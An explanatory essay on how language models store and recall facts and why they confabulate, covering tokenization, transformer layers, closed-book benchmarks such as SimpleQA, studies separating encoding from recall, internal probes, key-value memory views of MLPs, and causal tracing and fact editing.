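# How Language Models Recall Facts and Why They Confabulate, Compared with Human Memory

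## Language models, training text and factual questions

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every possible next piece of text, the probability that it comes next. The pieces are tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks. Because the program receives tokens and not letters, it can fail at tasks that look trivial. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of the string DEEPSEEK, which may reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. When they asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the string contains, it returned 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. (There is one.)

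To write a whole answer, the program computes the probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It usually picks at random, favouring likelier tokens, so the same question can produce different answers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write everything this way, whether it is a sonnet or the name of a capital city.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the program uses in the multiplications and additions that turn input into output. The weights start out random, and pretraining gives them useful values. Developers run the program over an enormous collection of web pages, books and other documents, and at each position they compare its prediction with the token that actually follows. The penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty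 of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model learns to predict "Paris" after "The capital of France is" because those words appear together in many documents, and weights that make "Paris" likely there give a lower penalty, without anyone entering the fact separately.

Nothing in pretraining separates true sentences from false ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, explains that the training text is not labeled true or false. The model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution.

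Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. After a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions of the same kind. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on sample conversations, then have it generate answers and adjust its weights to make highly rated answers more probable. Kalai and colleagues note that developers often also want post-training to reduce false statements.

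### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, so each position in the text has its own vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. The vector at each position is therefore a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. At first it holds little more than the identity of its token, and it gathers information as it passes through the layers.

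Each layer has two sublayers. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, it scores how well that position's vector matches its own and every earlier position's vector, turns the scores into shares that sum to one, and adds in a mixture of information from those positions in proportion to their shares. In "The capital of France is", attention can carry information from "France" to "is", the position where the model predicts the next token.

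The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works at one position at a time and has no access to the rest. It multiplies the vector by a large table of weights, damps or removes the negative results, multiplies by a second table and adds the outcome to the running total. One can picture each row of the first table as a detector for some pattern in the vector, and the matching column of the second table as what gets added when that pattern turns up. In most transformers the MLPs hold the larger part of the weights. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does this to the vector $x$ at one position:

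$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(x, \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x').$$

After the last layer, the program multiplies the vector at the final position by one more table to get a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities with the formula $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

Probabilities make it awkward to track what each part of such a network contributes, so researchers often use log-odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, the odds are 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, and the log-odds are $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. An even chance has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.2 has log-odds of −1.39. Influences that multiply the odds add to the log-odds. Multiplying the odds by four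 always adds 1.39 to the log-odds, but it raises a probability of 50% to 80% and a probability of 80% to only about 94%.

The network's scores also use this scale. The difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the odds between them, so if "Paris" leads "Lyon" by 3, the model is about 20 times as likely to produce "Paris" as "Lyon". Because every sublayer adds its output to a running total, we can examine how much of that lead came from each sublayer. Some theories of human memory also use log-odds to add up evidence that a person will need a given memory.

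### Weights and prompt

A language model can get an answer from its weights or from its prompt, the text it is given. If a user types only "What is the capital of France?", the answer has to come from the weights. This is called parametric memory, because weights are also known as parameters. If the user pastes in an email saying that Thursday's meeting has moved to room 12 and asks where the meeting is, the answer is in the prompt, and attention can carry it from there to the end of the text. An ordinary chatbot's weights don't change during a conversation, so it does not learn about room 12 the way it learned about Paris.

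*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compared models trained on ordinary text with models trained on anonymised text, and tested how well each recalled facts without a supporting passage. On LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank facts, a model with 1.7 billion weights scored 34.7% after ordinary training and 3.9% after training on anonymised text. The anonymised-text models could still work from a passage in the prompt, and in that setting their probabilities matched their accuracy somewhat better than those of the ordinary models.

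A passage in the prompt helps even when the model has already trained on it. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a family of small models with public training data, by putting a passage from that data containing the answer into the prompt. Accuracy rose sharply at every model size, though the relative gain was smaller for larger models. So a model can train on a text that contains an answer and still fail to produce the answer without the text in its prompt. Comparisons with human memory must also distinguish between using the prompt and recalling from the weights. An experimenter who gives a model a word list and then asks which words were on it is testing how well the model uses its prompt, and learns little about recall from the weights.

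### Closed-book questions

To test the weights alone, researchers ask closed-book questions, a term from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020). In that paper's experiments the model got only the question, whereas most earlier question-answering systems received an article containing the answer or could search for one. Chatbots now routinely search the web, so testers have to turn search off, which makes a large difference to scores. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports near-perfect results on its own closed-book test when models can use tools.

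A question can't test recall if its answer never appeared in the training text. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) therefore limits its closed-book part to questions whose answers Wikipedia supports, since models have probably trained on Wikipedia. It also requires each question to ask about a fact that doesn't change, such as the capital of France, or to specify a date, such as who was US president in 1995.

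The most common grading scheme comes from SimpleQA, a test that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Each response gets one of three grades. For example, one question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst.

- A response is correct if it contains the full answer and nothing that contradicts it: "Wout Weghorst".
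- It is incorrect if it contradicts the answer in any way, even with a hedge. Naming Weghorst and adding that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too counts as incorrect.
- It is not attempted if it leaves the answer out, at least in part, without contradicting it, as "I don't know" does.

A second language model does the grading. Wei and colleagues read 300 of its grades themselves and disagreed with two.

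SimpleQA has 4,326 deliberately hard questions. Human question-writers saw four responses from OpenAI models to each draft question and could keep it only if at least one response was wrong. A second person then answered the question independently, and it stayed in the set only if the two people's answers agreed. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno), and another asks whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985 (Akiko Kumahira). Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions or reference answers are faulty.

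Haas and colleagues, at Google, thought the test was noisier than that figure suggests. They found 119 questions on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They removed near-duplicates and ambiguous items, balanced the topics, set an acceptable range for many numerical answers, and preferred questions that leading models got wrong. The remaining 1,000 questions make up SimpleQA Verified. A typical item asks for the exact birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test on many models, reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that about 22% of the answers are dates, 20% are people and 19% are numbers. Both versions test obscure details, picked partly because models of 2024 and early 2025 missed them, so a score on either is not an estimate of the share of all facts that a model knows.

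The three grades also separate wrong answers from declined ones, which a plain accuracy figure does not. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA its o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions correctly and its later gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% and declined 1%, while the newer model was wrong on 26% and declined 52%. To get a single number, Wei and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly, $a$, and the share correct among those attempted, $b$, which gives $F = 2ab/(a+b)$. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 was right on 54.1% of the questions it attempted, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.9%. However, Claude Opus 4 attempted only about a third of the questions, so its $F$ was 28.3, compared with Gemini's 55.6.

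Scores have risen quickly since then. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% of SimpleQA Verified correctly in that comparison. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro a few months later, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page gives 94% as the best score of any model. Some of the difference may come from the wording of the prompt. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that wrong answers carry no penalty and that they should give their single best guess. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had declined 2%. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. Public test questions can also leak into the training text and raise scores, which Epoch AI suspects happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

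### The capital and the birthday

None of this explains a model's wrong answers. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion weights, for the birthday of their paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, as a closed-book question. They told it to reply only if it knew the answer, and to give only the day and month in figures. It answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01 in three tries. All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, and the instruction to answer only if it knew had made no visible difference.

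Each wrong reply was a real calendar date in the requested format, but the model lacked the correct date for this person. The variation in its replies suggests that its probability was spread over many dates, with no strong favourite. In the same study, three chatbots were asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. They gave three plausible computer-science titles, placed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007. None had the right title or the right year. Researchers often call a specific false answer built from general patterns a confabulation.

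Yet large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, as Kalai and colleagues point out, and they name the capital of France without trouble. Whether or not a model has learned the answer, the prompt passes through the same layers and weights, which produce a probability for every token. A transformer can't return an empty result, as a database does when it has no entry for a name, because its scores always convert into probabilities that sum to one. "I don't know" is another string of tokens that competes with the dates for probability. Kalai and colleagues trace the invented dates to the statistics of pretraining, and they attribute their persistence to the way developers test models. Newer models do better. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra hallucinated about half as much as its predecessor on a test of knowledge,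 though it still did so often.

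## When a fact counts as stored, recalled or recognised

The rock band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A language model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played, but name the wrong band when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A developer can't tell from an accuracy score alone whether the model lacks the fact or has it and fails to produce it. A bigger model or more training text may supply a missing fact, while a model that already has the fact in its weights may need only better post-training, or some reasoning before it answers.

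*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the Oasis example to introduce definitions that separate the two cases. Under these definitions, a model encodes a fact if the fact is stored in its weights, and recalls it if it can also produce the fact in answer to questions. A shorter account of the same work, *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), adds recognition, which means identifying the correct fact among alternatives. Outsiders can't inspect the weights of most commercial models, so Calderon and colleagues test encoding, recall and recognition through the models' answers.

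### One success or four

Their facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Each fact links a subject, which comes first in the text, to an object. A direct question has the object as its answer, and a reverse question has the subject. For example, one page is about Love and Money, a Scottish band that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form. The band is the subject and Paterson is the object.

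To test encoding, the researchers give the model the page's text up to just before Paterson's name and let it continue, much as it did in pretraining. A chatbot might continue the sentence in some other sensible way, so a second task gives the same text followed by a question about the bassist's name. The researchers turn off reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before its final answer, in both tasks because the model might otherwise work out the answer from other facts.

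To test knowledge, they use four closed-book questions without the page. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one version close to Wikipedia's wording and one in everyday language. The model answers every question eight times. If $c_q$ of the answers to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the question's grade is $g(q) = c_q/(c_q+i_q)$, and the model passes if the grade is above one half. With $E_f$ for the two encoding tasks about a fact $f$ and $Q_f$ for the four questions, the definitions are:

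$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one task, and as known if it passes all four questions. One pass is enough for encoding because success is better evidence that a fact is stored than failure is that it isn't. A model that usually puts Paterson's name in the right place probably has the fact, whereas a model that fails may only have continued the sentence differently. Knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction, so failing even one question puts it in doubt.

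Combining the two tests, with and without reasoning, gives five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile in four of the models Calderon and colleagues tested. Gemma 3 is a family of open models from Google, and 27B and 1B stand for 27 billion and 1 billion weights.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
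| Direct recall | yes | yes, without reasoning | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model could know a fact without reasoning and still fail both encoding tasks. This happened for fewer than 0.5% of facts in every model, and the researchers attributed it to noise.

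### Thirteen models and 2,150 facts

The test set, WikiProfile, began with 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out candidate facts, wrote the questions and used Google Search to check that each question had a single answer. A fact was dropped if any of its questions failed this check. The researchers then read the 237 most suspicious-looking facts and removed 43. Each of the remaining 2,150 facts had ten questions: the two encoding tasks, the four closed-book questions and a multiple-choice version of each closed-book question. Thirteen models answered every question eight times with reasoning and eight times without, for a total of about 4.5 million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the answers, and a grader built on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160.

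Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With reasoning, these figures fell to 11% and 12%. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded almost nine in ten of the facts it still didn't know after reasoning.

As the Gemma 3 models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion weights, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scale improves storage but doesn't necessarily improve access. However, a model that stores more facts also has more stored facts it can fail to recall. In their data, the smallest Gemma directly recalled about 6% of the facts it encoded, and the largest about 47%. Larger models in this family were therefore better at recalling what they stored, though even the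 largest directly recalled less than half of it.

The models did worst on rare facts. The researchers compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of five points. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points. For the strongest models tested, most of the difference between rare and popular facts arose after storage, whereas earlier studies had usually attributed errors on rare facts to limited capacity.

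All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12 of the 13, also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5, for example, passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%.

Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's popularity gap from about 21 points to 12.5 and GPT-5's direction gap from 9 points to 2. Models specially trained to reason recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they encoded but did not know directly, and only 5 to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. We would expect this difference if reasoning mostly brings out stored facts, although the second range is based on few facts, since there were only about 40 that Gemini 3 Pro had not encoded. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning helps a model reach answers to simple factual questions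 that it almost never reaches otherwise.

### Recognition without recall

Reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones when the models could choose from four options. For example, a model asked which band Bobby Paterson formed with three people from Friends Again could pick from Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. Reverse questions were now easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it.

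I don't think the result goes that far.

When Love and Money is one of the options, a model can start from the band and get to Paterson, the direction in which Wikipedia presents the fact. It could then choose correctly even if it had no usable link from Paterson to the band. Multiple-choice questions also let a model eliminate options. Friends Again, for example, is an unlikely answer because the question already mentions it.

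Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, tested how well models can choose a word by such inference. They gave six open models dictionary-style definitions and asked for the word, counting a failure only if the word never appeared in 21 attempts. The models failed on 15 to 29% of the English items, but picked most of the words they had failed to produce when given four options. The researchers then replaced the right word with a wrong one that suited the definition fairly well. Models chose this substitute in 28 to 41% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. When the right word was among the options, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the substitute. That margin is an upper limit on how much stored knowledge of the word contributes, because the right word also fits the definition better.

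Answering correctly after a hint is stronger evidence that a model has stored a fact than choosing the answer from a list, because the model still has to produce the answer. Given a definition of "unilateralism", the model Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21. When Xia and colleagues added that the word begins with u, it answered "unilateralism" in 20 of 20 tries. Across all the English failures, the success rate was 61.6% with the correct first letter, 11.2% in another round of attempts without a hint, and 4.8% with a wrong first letter. The letter may help the model retrieve the word, or it may narrow a search through words that fit the definition, and the experiment can't fully separate the two. The same hint corrected only 2% of 300 items that were not about vocabulary.

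A larger hint does work for facts. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) began the answers of 16 open models with the first token of the correct answer, which can be a few letters or a whole word. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Some of these corrections may be guesses, since anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with P might say Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore took questions where the correct start was not among a model's leading candidates, and compared it with a wrong start of the same type and similar probability. Four models continued the correct start more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. So the models had some information about the right answer beyond the hint, but the preference was modest, and they rarely found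 the right start by themselves.

Further training can also damage recall but leave recognition almost intact. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning on new examples cut a model's score on open-ended trivia questions from 63.1% to 43.8%, while its multiple-choice accuracy on the same facts barely changed.

### Rankings inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for stored facts without waiting for the model to produce them. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. They collect many candidate answers to a question, give each a score $S$, and pair every correct candidate $a$ with every incorrect candidate $\tilde a$. Knowledge of the answer is the share of pairs in the right order:

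$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(a) > S(\tilde a)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

The result depends on where the scores come from. External scores use the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal scores can use the vectors inside the network. Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from those vectors whether an answer is correct. If the internal scores rank answers better than every external score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

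One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The researchers accepted both Volvo answers as correct and compared each with four wrong candidates, making eight pairs. The generation probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of the eight pairs, so $K$ was 0.375. The probe scored both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so its $K$ was 1.

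The full experiment used three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered each question 1,000 times. On average, measured knowledge was 40% higher with internal scores than with the best external score; the difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the candidates, and in 9% of questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer although the model had never generated it. Under stricter conditions, including a generation probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

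In those cases the researchers had to supply the right answer, so the ranking is closer to recognition than to recall. The ranking also differs from encoding as Calderon and colleagues define it, because nobody gave the model a Wikipedia paragraph about the bus to complete. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some hidden knowledge consists of facts the model would produce in the right context.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) casts doubt on how much probes add. In a controlled test of whether models can tell valid answers from invalid ones, the difference between a model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the answers well without a probe. Adding a probe improved the ranking score, which has a maximum of 1, by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion weights and by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. When models generated the answers, a baseline built on ten surface features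 of the text matched or beat the probes on new data. The results in *Inside-Out* partly support this, since the probability of "True" beat the other external scores in every setting and explains why Llama's gap was small. If the newer findings also hold for questions like the one about the bus, part of the 40% gap is due to the choice of external score.

Researchers can also find evidence of unused knowledge without a probe. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that in a substantial share of hallucinations, post-trained models assigned considerable probability to the correct answer but still produced a wrong one. This was more common in larger models. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that a model rewarded for its own rare correct answers began to give them reliably, although it had received no new facts. A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the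 fact.

### How much depends on the definitions

The test behind the high encoding rates is generous. A median of 100 words precedes the missing name, which might be enough for a good guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by instructing Gemini to reject guessable items, such as the missing words "South Africa" in a sentence that places an airline in Johannesburg. The smallest Gemma encoded only 14% of the facts from the same passages, so the passages alone don't let every model guess the answers. But larger models guess better, and a language model judged which items were hard to guess. A firmer check would use pages about events after a model's training ended, which the model could complete correctly only by guessing or inference. The passages also contain clues that the closed-book questions leave out, which may explain some of the gap between encoding and recall.

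Wikipedia is also a favourable source. The researchers chose it because models have very likely trained on it and even small ones should have stored some of its facts, but they caution that the results may not hold for other text. The 95 to 98% therefore applies to fairly prominent facts in an encyclopedia. The researchers also had to assume that the models had seen the pages, and used page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in the training data.

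Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, avoided that assumption by testing OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. Their rare facts were about entities that appear exactly once in that text. A probe reached 84% on these facts, while the models expressed only 54% in their answers, and the gap narrowed in larger models. The two percentages measure different things, so subtracting them does not give the share of facts the models store but don't express. The result still supports a gap between storage and expression in models whose training text is known to contain the facts.

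The definition of knowledge is stricter than the definition of encoding. A model that passed each of the four questions 95% of the time, independently, would pass all four for only 81% of facts. Calderon and colleagues tested whether wording affected success rates and found no significant difference between the two phrasings in any of 104 comparisons. Those rates were calculated across all facts, however, so a model could still pass one phrasing of a particular fact and fail the other. Changing the pass mark altered the percentages but not the main pattern. The strongest models encoded nearly all the facts even when a pass required more than 99% correct answers.

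The direction of the question makes a bigger difference. Both encoding tasks have the same answer as the direct questions, so looking only at encoded facts could make reverse questions seem harder than they are. The researchers repeated the comparison on all facts, and separately for each type of answer, and reverse questions remained harder. The larger models failed only the reverse questions for 40 to 50% of the facts that counted as unknown. If direct recall requires passing all four questions, GPT-5 did not directly recall about 35% of the facts it encoded. If it requires passing only the two direct questions, that figure falls to 17%.

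## How a transformer finds a fact in its weights

When a model recalls a fact without reasoning first, it has to find the answer in a single pass through its layers. Researchers study this pass with short prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", the opening example in *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024). The subject is the Colosseum, the relation is "is in the country of", and the missing attribute is Italy.

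Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vectors at "Colosseum" are the same whether the prompt goes on to ask about the building's country, city or age. The network could collect facts about the Colosseum there, before it reaches the question, or only at the final "of".

### From the Colosseum to Italy

In the first models that researchers examined closely, much of the work happens in advance. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly, and described recall in three steps. For our prompt, these would be:

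1. In the early layers, the vector at the last token of "Colosseum" picks up attributes of the building, such as Rome and Italy.
2. Information from "is in the country of" reaches the last position.
3. In later layers, attention extracts Italy from the subject's vector and adds it at the last position, where the model predicts the next token.

The evidence comes from disabling parts of the network during a run and measuring what changes. To test the first step, the researchers had to work out what the subject's vector contained partway through the network. They multiplied it by the table that normally turns the final vector into token scores, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the upper-middle layers, nearly half of these tokens, not counting common words, appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The list for Iron Man included Marvel, Avenger and Stark, and the list for Sukarno,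 Indonesia's first president, included Indonesia and Jakarta, but also Thailand and Bangkok. When the researchers set the early MLP outputs at the subject's position to zero, ten layers at a time, the share of related tokens in GPT-2 XL fell by about 88%. Doing the same to the attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%.

To test the second step, they blocked the last position from receiving information from certain words, across several neighbouring layers at once. Blocking the words outside the subject, which express the relation, lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking the relation had its largest effect in earlier layers than blocking the subject did, so the last position receives information about the relation first and then the answer from the subject.

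The third step depends on attention heads. Each attention sublayer has several heads, each with its own weights for choosing positions and for transforming the information it carries. Geva and colleagues converted the attention sublayers' updates at the last position into token scores. For 68% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, the model's final answer was the top token in at least one of these updates, compared with 31% for the MLPs' updates. When they blocked attention to the subject, the attention figure fell to 30%. It also fell, by up to half, when they replaced the subject's vectors with versions from earlier layers, which contained fewer attributes. Extraction therefore depends on the enrichment in the first step.

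The attention heads do more than copy the answer from the subject's vector. Just before extraction, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens in that vector, and the attention update moved it to first place. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, the researchers found a head whose weights linked the subject's tokens to the answer. So even in this account, the MLPs don't hold all the factual information.

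### Keys and values

The MLPs' part in the first step fits an older idea, that an MLP works like a memory with keys and values. The pattern detectors in its first table are the keys $k_i$, and the matching columns of its second table are the values $v_i$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i,$$

where $f$ removes or damps negative numbers. Each pair is one neuron.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what the keys match. Their model had 16 layers with 4,096 key-value pairs in each. They sampled 160 keys, found the training passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key in layer 6 responded to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to texts about television shows. The values were harder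 to interpret. In the upper layers, the token a value promoted most was the word that followed the passage that most strongly activated its key in up to 3.5% of pairs, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

A layer combines the output of many key-value pairs at once. A typical text activated hundreds of pairs in a layer, between 10% and 50% of the total. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the whole layer ranked highest was not the top token of any single pair. Researchers still use the key-value reading, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), but it doesn't imply that one neuron stands for "Colosseum" and stores "Italy" as its value.

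A simpler memory shows how such blending can produce errors. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the MLP's second table as a linear associative memory, a model that dates from the 1970s. In its simplest form, we store facts by multiplying each value by its key and adding up the results:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}.$$

Here $v k^{\top}$ is a table whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$-th number in $v$ times the $b$-th number in $k$. To look up a fact, we multiply $W$ by its key. If all keys have length 1, the result is

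$$W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i.$$

We get the value we wanted, plus every other value multiplied by the overlap $k_i \cdot k_j$ between its key and ours. The overlap is 1 for keys that point in the same direction and 0 for keys at right angles.

Suppose the memory holds two facts, that the Colosseum is in Italy and the Parthenon is in Greece. Let the keys be $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, which both have length 1 and overlap by 0.6. Let the first number in a value stand for Italy and the second for Greece, so that $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$. Then

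$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W k_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

When we ask about the Colosseum, Italy scores 1 and Greece scores 0.6. If the rest of the network multiplies these scores by five and there are no other candidates, Italy gets a probability of 88%. Without the overlap, it would get 99%. If we add another Greek temple whose key also overlaps with the Colosseum's by 0.6, Greece's score rises to 1.2 and the model puts the Colosseum in Greece, even though the correct value is still in the memory at full strength.

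How often this happens depends on how similar the keys are. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a memory of this type that works well because its vectors are almost at right angles to each other. This is easy to achieve with many dimensions, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/64. However, the Colosseum and the Parthenon appear in similar texts, so a model may well give them keys that are more similar than random ones.

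Training can also do better than simple addition. For our two facts, the table

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

returns both values exactly, because the negative entry cancels the overlap. Perfect cancellation for arbitrary facts becomes impossible once there are more keys than dimensions, which is one way to run into a storage limit. Still, shallow transformers can store a lot this way. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) shows that they can combine several associative memories to reach nearly the best possible capacity. Related memories compete in people too, although that doesn't mean the mechanism is the same.

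The memory also works in only one direction. Multiplying $W$ by a key gives the value, but multiplying it by the value doesn't generally give back the key. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why models that learn "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, though they call their evidence for this indirect.

### Locating and editing a fact

Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing, which takes three runs, to find where in the network a fact is. In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts Seattle, while the researchers record its vectors. In the second, they add random noise to the initial vectors for the subject, which usually stops the model from predicting Seattle. In the third, they add the noise again but restore one recorded vector, at a single position and layer. If Seattle becomes more likely again,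 that vector carried information the model needed.

Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points in GPT-2 XL. Restoring just the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall the facts.

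They tested this by rewriting facts in a single MLP layer. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they recorded the key $k_*$ that the layer produces for the Space Needle and searched for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer Paris. They then replaced the layer's second table $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}.$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives $v_*$, because the fraction adds exactly the difference between the old value and the new one. The table $C$ summarises which keys the layer produces on ordinary text, and including it limits how much the edit changes other facts. In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

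Both results strongly influenced later work, and for a while they seemed to support each other. But if tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J and found almost no connection between tracing results and editing success. They edited each fact at several layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, although edits in layers 4 to 9 worked well.

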